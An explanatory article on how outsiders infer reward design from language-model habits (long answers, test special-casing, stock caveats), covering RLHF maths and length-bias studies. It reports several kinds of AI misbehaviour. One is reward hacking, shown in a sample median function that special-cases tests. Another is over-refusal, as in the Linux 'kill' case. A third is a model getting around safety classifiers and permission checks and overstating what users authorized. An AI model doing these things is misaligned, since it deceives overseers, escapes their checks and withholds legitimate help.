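# Inferring Reward Design from Verbosity, Test Special-Casing and Hedging in Language Models

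## What are rewards, and how do they leave traces in a model's behavior?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores a system's behavior. A training algorithm uses rewards to adjust the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely and low-scoring behavior less likely. The companies that make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use rewards to turn a large language model, a program that predicts text, into one that answers questions, writes software and declines dangerous requests. A company's reward design is its choice of data, graders, automated tests and penalties, and how much weight to give each. Together, these choices determine which behavior scores highly in training.

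Developers rarely publish these choices, so people outside the companies try to infer them from traces. A trace is a habit in a model's output that may reveal something about its training, such as a tendency to give long answers or add stock warnings.

### The stages of training

Users of an imaginary assistant will ask it how to find the median of a list of numbers (the middle value when the numbers are sorted) in the programming language Python.

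Training starts with *pretraining* on an enormous body of text. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the algorithm makes the token that actually follows more probable. It minimizes −log p(next token | preceding text), averaged over all the text. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training data contained more than 10 trillion tokens. Nobody grades answers at this stage. The score measures how closely the model's predictions match the documents, and the developer shapes it by choosing and filtering them. If most tutorials explain the median at length, the model will tend to do so too, even before any reward is used.

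In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer shows the model good answers to sample prompts, and the algorithm raises the probability of those answers token by token, as before, so whoever writes the answers sets the standard. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert describes early versions of this stage as driven by carefully written human answers. Older models can also supply examples. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can pass on habits as well as skills.

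Picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, and *preference training* relies on that. The assistant produces two replies to the median question, perhaps a one-line function call and a page of explanation, and a labeler marks the better one. Labelers may use a scale with five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain choice before training. The marked pairs are the preference data. From them the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual recipe assumes that

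P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and fits r so that the labelers' actual choices come out as probable as possible. Equal scores imply a coin flip. A lead of 2 points implies that labelers pick A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then has the assistant write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant to maximize the average of

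r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the assistant's probability of giving the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, which is the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. The subtracted term penalizes drift from the reference model, and the developer sets its weight, β. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly.

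Several parties shape this score. The developer and a data vendor agree on instructions that spell out priorities and corner cases, and the vendor's workers apply them, though sometimes an AI model does the labeling instead. The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. He also describes biases that enter the data even though they aren't in the instructions. For instance, labelers tend to favor longer answers and answers that agree with the user.

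The last stage is *reinforcement learning on checkable tasks*. A program can run the assistant's median function on the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the result is 2. The answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes every such test and 0 otherwise. This is a unit-test reward, and math problems with known solutions can be scored in a similar way. No labeler judges the style of the answer. Which answers score highly depends on the people who wrote the tests and on what else the developer decides to count.

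In practice, developers repeat stages of this sequence. By Lambert's count, Meta collected preference data in 14 stages for Llama 2, which it released in 2023.

### Reward hacking

Most of these scores stand in for something harder to measure, such as a labeler's approval for a helpful answer or a passed test for working code. Because the two can differ, a system may find a strategy that scores highly but that its designers neither expected nor wanted, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) calls reward hacking.

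One of Rogero's examples is a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball while a human judged its success. The claw hovered in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the observer's viewpoint. Because the observer approved anything that looked right, training reinforced the appearance of a grasp. Systems can learn such behavior without intending to deceive. Rogero describes early systems as finding it more or less by accident and keeping it because it scored well.

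Reward hacking does not require reinforcement learning. Rogero applies the term to a model that researchers trained on labeled chest scans to detect pneumonia. The model picked up on which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. An outsider who spots a shortcut in a model's behavior therefore can't tell from the shortcut alone which kind of training produced it.

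The strength of a habit also depends on how hard the developer trains the model to maximize the reward. *Over Optimization*, another chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes how real quality typically improves at first and then declines as training raises the reward model's score. A larger β slows the decline. Two developers using the same flawed reward model could therefore release assistants with the same habit, obvious in one and barely noticeable in the other.

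### Three traces and the usual reading of each

Suppose someone asks a model for the boiling point of water at sea level. It answers 100 °C, then adds a paragraph on air pressure, a list of boiling points at five altitudes and a summary. Outsiders often read this kind of length as a sign that the reward model scored longer answers higher. The proposed mechanism is that labelers picked the longer answer more often than its quality deserved, the reward model learned from those choices to score length, and reinforcement learning then trained the model to write longer answers.

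The next specimen is code. Someone gives a model two tests and asks for a function that computes the median of any list. The model writes:

```python
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if numbers == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
    return 0
```

Both tests pass, but the function is useless for almost every other list. This is *special-casing*, where code returns the answers that particular tests expect without solving the general problem. The usual interpretation is that the developer trained the model with a unit-test reward, which would have given this function the same score as a correct one.

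In a third request, a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The model gives sound instructions, then warns that knives can cause serious injury and recommends consulting a professional. Outsiders tend to attribute such *formulaic caveats* to preference data with many pairs in which labelers preferred the answer that refused or came close to refusing. The warning about injury is a safety caveat, which a model adds because the subject seems risky. An epistemic hedge, such as "I am not certain this angle suits your blade", expresses the model's confidence in its own answer. The two can look alike, but rewarding caution about dangerous subjects does not by itself reward honesty about uncertainty.

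### From reward to habit, and from habit to reward

All three readings infer a cause from a habit, while most research tests whether a cause produces a habit. To test whether a reward causes a habit, a researcher can train two copies of a model that differ only in the reward (a matched pair) and compare what they write. Inferring the reward from the habit is harder, because the answer also depends on how often the habit appears in models trained without that reward. The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the habit is if the developer made the design choice than if not. For example, a length-biased reward model can cause long answers, but so can many long tutorials in the pretraining text, so showing that the reward can cause long answers doesn't establish that it did in a particular model.

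Even when a problem clearly comes from preference training, the exact fault is hard to identify. The reward model may fit the labelers' choices poorly or overfit a limited sample of them, or the reinforcement learning itself may go wrong. Lambert calls it an open question which of these errors causes which failure.

Lambert discusses a case from 2023 in which some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, that is, to stop a program. One declined to harm processes "or any other living being". Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method, as critics did when they attributed the refusals to "too much RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In his account, the method and the developer's guidelines for the data set an intended balance between safety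 and other abilities, the results varied around that target, and the way companies deployed the models also contributed to the refusals.

Every trace can be affected by the system prompt, which is text that a company places before the user's message and that the user usually can't see. An instruction to be thorough can lengthen a model's answers even if its reward never favored length, and an instruction to be brief can hide wordiness that the reward encouraged.

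Companies use prompts to compensate for flaws in training. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed the problem on claude.ai by changing the system prompt, and left the fix in training to later models. Anyone who tested only the website after that change would have seen the patched behavior and learned little about the reward. OpenAI gives developers suggested prompts that address behavior observed in GPT-6 Astra. Testers can learn more when they set the system prompt themselves, though separate safety filters may still intercept a question or an answer.

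### What developers disclose

It would be simpler to read a published reward design than to infer it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall reflects a stricter test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others harder to meet. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

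One indicator bears directly on rewards. A developer earns the point by clearly describing the learning objective of each training stage it discloses, or at least the nature of the change made there. Roughly half of the companies disclosed their stages and objectives, a smaller share than in earlier editions. The indicator's wording seems to let a developer earn the point without publishing any graders, labeling instructions or penalty weights. On the 34 indicators that cover data, computing power and training methods, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three points each, while IBM earned all 34. Wan and colleagues take that gap as a sign that secrecy about these topics is largely a company's choice.

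System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a new model, add little on this point. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three short paragraphs long. It explains that the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before answering, but it names no reward. The card's overview credits better alignment partly to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning" without describing them. The public summary that OpenAI filed for the same model under the European Union's AI Act covers the sources and quantities of data but has no entry for rewards, graders or preference labels.

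Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, says that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in the company's published constitution. It adds that crowd workers help through "preference selection". Its account of the training process omits how their judgments become scores and what else counts toward them.

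Some information goes to governments and other parties privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws are moving toward such private disclosure, but argues that it cannot by itself create the trust that public disclosure does.

Suppose a developer says it does not reward its autonomous model for finishing tasks by any means necessary, and a customer wants to check this before giving the model access to company servers. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks switched off. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorized. Anthropic interprets these actions as "aimed at completing the user's task" and serving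 no independent goal. A reward that counted finished tasks and ignored broken rules could produce this behavior. So could a reward that penalized broken rules whenever the grader noticed them, if the grader sometimes missed one. The customer could not tell from these incidents alone which reward the developer used.

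## When does a behavior count as evidence of a particular reward?

The strength of a trace as evidence for a design choice is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(trace | design) / P(trace | no such design).

An observer also needs a prior, which is how probable the design seemed before anyone looked at the model's output. Bayes' rule combines the two most simply in terms of odds, the probability that the developer made the choice divided by the probability that it did not:

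odds after seeing the trace = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of models trained with a length-biased reward model write long answers, and that 60% of models trained without one do too. Seeing long answers then multiplies the odds that the reward model was length-biased by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. An observer who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends at 1.5 to 1, which is 60%. Another observer starts at 95%, because labelers are known to like long answers, and goes from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 28.5 to 1, which is just under 97%. The second observer may feel that the long answers confirmed the theory, but was already almost as confident before seeing them.

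With the same numbers, short answers would be more informative than long ones. Only 10% of models with the biased reward write short answers, compared with 40% of other models, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25 and a 50% prior probability that a model had the biased reward drops to 20%.

A behavior can be rare and still be strong evidence of a particular reward. Suppose 30% of models trained with a length-biased reward pad their answers even when the user asks for a single word, while 2% of other models do. The padding is then 15 times as likely under the biased reward, so observing it raises the probability that a model was trained with that reward from 50% to about 94%. Behaviors are therefore more useful as evidence when they are described narrowly, in a form that other causes seldom produce.

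Ratios from several traces multiply only if the traces are independent within each group of models. Suppose closing summaries also have a ratio of 1.5. If they were independent of long answers, the two traces together would raise the probability from 50% to 69%. But if the models that write long answers are exactly the ones that add summaries, the summaries provide no further evidence and the probability stays at 60%.

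In practice, nobody can look up the 90% or the 60%. Estimating the 90% requires a good number of models whose rewards are public, and estimating the 60% requires accounting for every other route to the habit, weighted by how common each is. Distillation can also make counts of released models misleading, since ten models trained on the outputs of one wordy model are closer to one observation than to ten.

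The top half of the ratio has a further difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described for human behavior. How probable a behavior is under a given reward depends on the process p that turns rewards into behavior:

P(behavior | reward) = Σ over p of P(behavior | reward, p) · P(p).

Without some view about p, the left side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. One of the simplest explanations is that the agent ignores its reward. Any sensible explanation also has an alternative that is about as simple, in which the agent has the opposite reward and minimizes it.

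For a language model, the training algorithm takes the place of p. Observers know much more about training algorithms than about how people plan. They can also dismiss the twin, since developers train models to raise the reward, not lower it. They still need an account of how much a reward of a given size changes behavior.

### From the reward to the model

The standard account follows from the objective introduced earlier, in which reinforcement learning maximizes the average of r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive the exact solution to this objective, crediting earlier work, and build a training method on it.

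Take one prompt x and define

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ over y of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

Now substitute this for r in the objective. The reference model cancels, and for any candidate model π the average becomes

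β · log Z(x) − β · Σ over y of π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π\*(y | x)].

The term β · log Z(x) does not depend on π. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π\*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

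To see how this affects length, suppose for simplicity that all long answers to a prompt earn the same score, and all short answers earn 1 point less. If the reference model writes long answers 30% of the time, the odds of a long answer are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. With β = 0.5, training multiplies those odds by exp(1 / 0.5) = exp(2), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 3.2, so the trained model writes long answers about 76% of the time.

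Other developers can arrive at the same place:

| Long answers in the reference model | Reward gap in favor of long answers | β | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 76% |
| 76% | 0 | any | 76% |

In the second row, the developer's reward model favors length only slightly, but the developer lets the assistant drift much further from the reference model. In the third row, there is no reward for length. The model was wordy before reinforcement learning, and training did not change that. Someone who measures only the released model sees 76% in each case, so the measurement has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of these designs.

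The share of long answers depends heavily on β. Rafailov and colleagues tried four values, from 0.05 to 5, in a single experiment in which a language model completed film reviews. With the gap of 1 and the 30% starting point used here, a β of 5 would make 34% of answers long, a change few users would notice. A β of 0.05 would make almost all of them long.

### From the model back to the reward

The rearranged equation also runs in the other direction. Given the probabilities that both models assign to an answer, it returns the reward, apart from the term β · log Z(x), which depends on the prompt but not on the answer. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, that term drops out:

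r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · (log[π\*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − log[π\*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]).

In the example, the probability of a long answer rose from 30% to 76%, a factor of about 2.5, and the probability of a short answer fell from 70% to 24%, a factor of about 0.34. The natural logarithms of these factors differ by 2. If β was 0.5, the reward gap was 1, and if β was 0.1, the gap was 0.2. Full access to both models therefore yields the reward divided by β, and the observer has to know β to get the reward itself.

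The inversion rests on several assumptions:

- Training ran until it reached the optimum, and the network was flexible enough to represent it.
- The developer used one fixed reward and a penalty of exactly this form.
- The observer has the right reference model, and can obtain the probabilities that both models assign to whole answers. Samples of text give only estimates of these, and poor ones for rare answers.
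- The company serves the model as it trained it, with no system prompt or sampling setting that shifts its answers.

Every language model defines an implicit reward through its log-probabilities, once someone has picked a reference model and a β (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*). The formula would return a "reward" for each answer even if a developer had produced the model by fine-tuning on recipes, without using a reward.

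Razin and colleagues compared implicit rewards, which are computed from a language model's log-probabilities, with ordinary reward models. They trained both on the same preference data, starting from the same language models, and found that the implicit rewards ranked paraphrased and translated answers less reliably. They attribute this to the implicit reward's dependence on the specific tokens in an answer. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. An observer who infers rewards from log-probabilities should therefore test several wordings of the same content before concluding that the developer rewarded the content.

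But log-probabilities can reveal training that doesn't show in a model's output. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues gave a small language model descriptions of graphs, which are networks of points and links, and trained it to prefer routes that visit every point once and return to the start. On graphs from outside the training data, its implicit reward was higher for the valid route than for an invalid one 99.3% of the time, yet the model never wrote a valid route itself. The valid routes had become more probable relative to the invalid ones but were still too improbable to appear. Anyone judging the model by its output would have concluded that nobody had rewarded it for correct routes.

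### Rewards that behavior cannot separate

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer rewards from behavior. Its basic difficulty, which predates language models, is that a large set of rewards makes the observed behavior optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the extreme case, a constant reward fits anything an agent does, because every action is optimal when all actions receive the same reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but the choice comes from the observer's rule rather than the data.

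Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed how much different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward. They treat a data source as a function from rewards to observations. If the function maps two rewards to the same observations, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them, and the reward is only partially identifiable.

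How much about the reward remains uncertain depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that always takes a best action reveals which actions are best but little about how much better they are, so length bonuses of 0.1 and 10 would look the same. If the agent instead chooses at random but favors better actions in a regular way, an observer can infer the size of those differences from how often it takes each action. A language model trained to the optimum above chooses this way, provided the observer can sample from it freely. Much of that information is lost if a company serves the model so that it always returns its most probable answer.

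Even the more informative agent's behavior does not fully determine its reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count how much remains undetermined. With n situations and k possible actions in each, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The agent's probabilities in each situation must sum to 1, so its behavior supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n free. For a chat model, the situations are prompts and the actions are complete answers, so one number per prompt is free. This is the term β · log Z(x) again. Rafailov and colleagues prove correspondingly that two rewards produce the same optimal model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. For example, a developer could add 10 points to every answer to a medical question, good or bad, without changing the trained model.

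When a model works in steps, a developer can reward intermediate steps without changing the total reward for a complete attempt, which is called *potential shaping*. For example, one developer might score only the final program that a coding agent writes, while another also adds a point when the agent writes a plan and subtracts it when the task ends. Every complete attempt earns the same total under both schemes, so training to the optimum gives the same agent, and an outsider can't tell from its behavior whether the developer rewarded the plan.

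*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends these results from finite lists of situations and actions to much more general ones. Rewards remain identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes in cases the agent never encounters. Those unseen cases matter for predicting behavior. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that two rewards may produce identical outputs during training but encourage very different behavior once the inputs change.

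Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover a reward up to a single constant by watching agents pursue it in two sufficiently different environments, if the observer knows how both environments work. An outsider with one released model usually has no second environment of this kind.

This ambiguity matters less for the habits discussed here. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm when all the remaining candidate rewards give the same answer to the question being asked. Whether a reward favored length depends on the difference in reward between a long and a short answer to the same prompt, and adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change that difference. The question could therefore be answered with the right reference model, the right β and a fully trained assistant, but outsiders rarely have any of the three.

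### Summed rewards, unfinished training and unknown reference models

Developers often add several scores together, such as a reward model's score, a score from automated tests and a penalty for length, but only the total enters the formula. The gap of 1 in the example could come entirely from a preference for length. It could equally be a gap of 1.5 from labelers who valued detail, minus a length penalty of 0.5. Both produce a model that writes long answers 76% of the time, even though the developer in the second case was trying to keep answers short.

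An observer can distinguish such components only by using answers in which they diverge, such as long answers with little detail and short answers with a lot. The reference model may almost never write such answers, which makes their probabilities hard to estimate.

Unfinished training also breaks the link between reward and behavior, because the formula describes the end point of training and developers may stop before reaching it. Suppose the developer with a gap of 1 and a β of 0.5 stops when the model writes long answers half the time. An observer who applies the formula would infer a gap of about 0.42.

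The film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that such shortfalls occur. They compared their method, which trains directly on preference pairs, with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The two optimize the same objective in theory, but their method reached a higher reward at every distance from the reference model, even against a version of PPO with access to the true reward. At least one of the algorithms must therefore have missed the shared optimum. Algorithms can also differ in their effect on length, which is a separate cause of long answers.

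Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild mistakes in an observer's assumption about how rewards produce behavior can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The logarithm in the formula illustrates this. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers, and the trained model writes one of them once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in 100,000, the implied reward gap at a β of 0.5 is 2.3. That is more than twice the gap that moved long answers from 30% to 76%, even though the trained model's rates for the two answers differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

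The reference model may be the hardest piece to obtain, since a developer can release the finished assistant without it. Rafailov and colleagues had this problem with a dataset of 170,000 conversations, in which an unidentified large language model had written the answers. As a substitute, they fine-tuned a publicly available model on the answers that labelers had preferred. This was adequate for training a new model, but when an outsider tries to measure a reward, any error in the substitute causes an error in the estimate. If the true reference model wrote long answers 30% of the time and the substitute does so 50% of the time, the inferred gap falls from 1 to 0.58. A substitute built from preferred answers is likely to err in this direction when labelers prefer long ones, because the fine-tuning has already made it more likely to write them.

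Repeated rounds of training add to the confusion. Suppose a developer trains with a reward r₁ and penalty weight β₁, then takes the result as the reference model for a second round with r₂ and β₂. If both rounds reach their optimum, applying the formula twice gives

final probability ∝ original probability × exp(r₁ / β₁ + r₂ / β₂).

The effects of successive training rounds add up, as summed rewards do. A developer who removed a length bias from the second reward model could still release a wordy assistant, because the second round starts from a model that the first round made wordy. An outsider who blamed the latest reward model would be wrong, although an earlier one did reward length.

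With this many unknowns, it is better to report a range of rewards than a single figure. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compute a spread of plausible rewards for a model in their experiments in *The Alignment Auditor*. In the length example, an outsider might know only that the released model writes long answers 76% of the time, and think that the reference model could have done so anywhere from 30% to 80% of the time and that β could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Even if training reached the optimum, the reward gap could then be anything from 2 points in favor of long answers to about 0.2 points against them.

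## Do long answers show that a reward model preferred length?

Researchers have shown repeatedly, mostly in small open models, that a reward that favors length produces longer answers. Inferring such a reward from long answers is less reliable, and has become even less so as developers have learned to correct for length.

### From a slight preference to a wordy assistant

The process starts with whoever labels the preference data, and they usually show a modest preference for longer answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in several preference datasets. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people rate chat models against each other, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In another dataset, labeled by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239.

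Word counts can't rule out that the longer answers were also better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested AI judges more directly, using 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Llama 3.3-70B picked the longer answer more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40. GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer by 12 points, a margin of only six pairs. If a developer uses an AI judge to label data, the labels may therefore favor longer answers strongly or hardly at all, depending on the judge.

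Even a small preference for length can have a large effect after training. Suppose a reward model scored two answers based only on which was longer, and labelers chose the longer one 55.7% of the time. The model that best fit their choices would score the longer answer about 0.23 points higher, because σ(0.23) ≈ 0.557. By the formula in the previous section, training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.23 / β). If the assistant wrote long answers 30% of the time before training, it would write them 40% of the time with β = 0.5, and more than 99% of the time with β = 0.04. These figures are only a rough illustration, because real reward models also score answers on their content.

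### The experiments that established the claim

The 55.7% and the β of 0.04 both come from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which traced the growth in answer length during reinforcement learning to the reward. Earlier researchers had noticed this growth but had mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the algorithm.

They trained versions of Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets. For WebGPT, people compared 19,600 pairs of long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes on Stack Exchange. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote under prompts designed to make one reply better than the other.

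| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after standard training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the standard reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
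| Average tokens with a length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |

The researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band to find out how much of the reward gain came from length. On WebGPT, only about 2% of the gain remained within bands, and the rest came from writing longer answers. The 2% is rough because few answers from the trained model were as short as those from the original. In a second run, a stronger penalty on drift from the original model kept the lengths closer together, and 15% of the gain remained. Comparing answers of equal length also removes the effect of anything that grows with length, including useful detail, so the other 85% to 98% of the gain isn't necessarily padding.

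The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 100-token answer earns 0.64 and a 156-token answer earns the maximum of 1. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with answers from the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates in the table are the shares of comparisons that each trained model won. The length-only reward came within two points of the standard reward on WebGPT and slightly exceeded it on the other two datasets.

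The learned reward and the length-only reward produced quite different answers on WebGPT, so the result does not show that the learned reward was only a preference for length. The standard model averaged 230 tokens, and the length-only model averaged 118. An answer of 230 tokens would score only 0.53 under the length formula, less than the 100-token answers from before training. Still, the judges saw little improvement from the learned reward beyond what a trivial formula could achieve.

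The judges did not simply choose the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, the average length rose to 141 tokens, but these answers won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the penalty on drift discouraged repetition, so the length-only model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

Their best evidence about cause comes from removing preference pairs from Stack until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score fell from 0.55 to −0.09. An assistant trained with the new reward model averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred it to the standard one 57% of the time. On RLCD, however, the same balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62,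 and the average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 82.

To find out why, the researchers examined how the reward models learned. Most pairs were hard for the models, which predicted a score difference near zero throughout training. They became confident mostly on pairs where labelers had preferred the longer answer. When they were confident but wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. A few easy examples may therefore teach a reward model to use length even when the dataset is balanced overall.

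For these models and datasets, preference data that mildly favored length produced reward models that gave longer answers higher scores, and these reward models made the assistants wordier. The experiments don't show how common long answers are without such a bias, and answers can also get longer in training that uses no reward model.

### Length, content and formatting in later studies

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. This pattern could explain why an assistant writes 100 tokens instead of 20, but not why it writes 300 instead of 150. The score may level off at a different length in datasets with longer answers.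 The curve also reflects any real advantage of longer answers, since a 20-token answer often leaves something out.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a reward model to ignore the fitted curve. The ordinary version, built on Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with labelers on 81% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer and 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The corrected version agreed on 74% and 66%. The team then used each reward model to label the same 8,000 pairs and trained an assistant on each set of labels. Answers averaged 254 tokens with the ordinary reward model and 174 with the corrected one. Little else differed between the two assistants, so the gap of about 80 tokens per answer can be attributed to the reward models.

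In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) separated content from length by using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers, changing either the length or the meaning while keeping the other the same. They counted a pair of answers as length-biased if more than half of the length changes reversed a reward model's choice between them. About 47% of nearly 50,000 pairs met this test. The sample included only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the share among all preference pairs is probably lower.

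Training a reward model on the rewritten pairs made the resulting assistant's answers about 45% shorter. The assistant's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's own preference for length, rose from 19% to 37%. The reward model improved less than these results suggest. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, it agreed with them 49% of the time, up from 25% but no better than chance.

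In the same experiment, the assistant trained with the uncorrected reward model wrote long answers, and that reward model did favor length. But the assistant's answers had been just as long before reinforcement learning began. An outsider who concluded from the long answers that the reward model had lengthened them would have been right that it favored length but wrong about where the length came from.

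A reward model can learn to prefer formatting in the same way as length, and from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every answer containing a list. It preferred the version with a list in 51% of test pairs that were otherwise identical. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. Adding about 100 of these pairs (0.14% of the data) raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%.

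Reinforcement learning then amplified the preference. Methods that repeatedly sampled new answers from the assistant and scored them produced more lists and bold text than a method that used a single batch of answers. Even a reward model trained without examples of either format increased the use of both in an assistant that already used them often. A habit of writing lists could therefore come from a hundred preference pairs that the developer never noticed, so it is weak evidence of what the preference data as a whole rewarded.

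In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences for length and structure with people's. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs and the version with a list in 89.5%. Their strong preference for lists was close to the human raters' preference, while their weaker preference for length differed more from the raters', so the size of a preference is a poor guide to whether it is an error.

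The researchers also found a possible source of the preference for lists in the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, labelers chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured. The five features in the study, which also included jargon, flattery and vagueness, had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices on the same rewritten answers.

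### When the longer answer is better

Length bias means favoring longer output regardless of quality, but a long answer may also be better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often rate detailed explanations above brief, vague ones, and that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero. Soumik tested five judges on 25 further pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, and each judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Choosing the longer answer was justified in these pairs, unlike in the padded ones.

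Users also sometimes ask for long answers. A reward model that gives a higher score to a 1,000-word essay when the user asked for 1,000 words is working as intended. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to treat requests for length separately from preferences about content.

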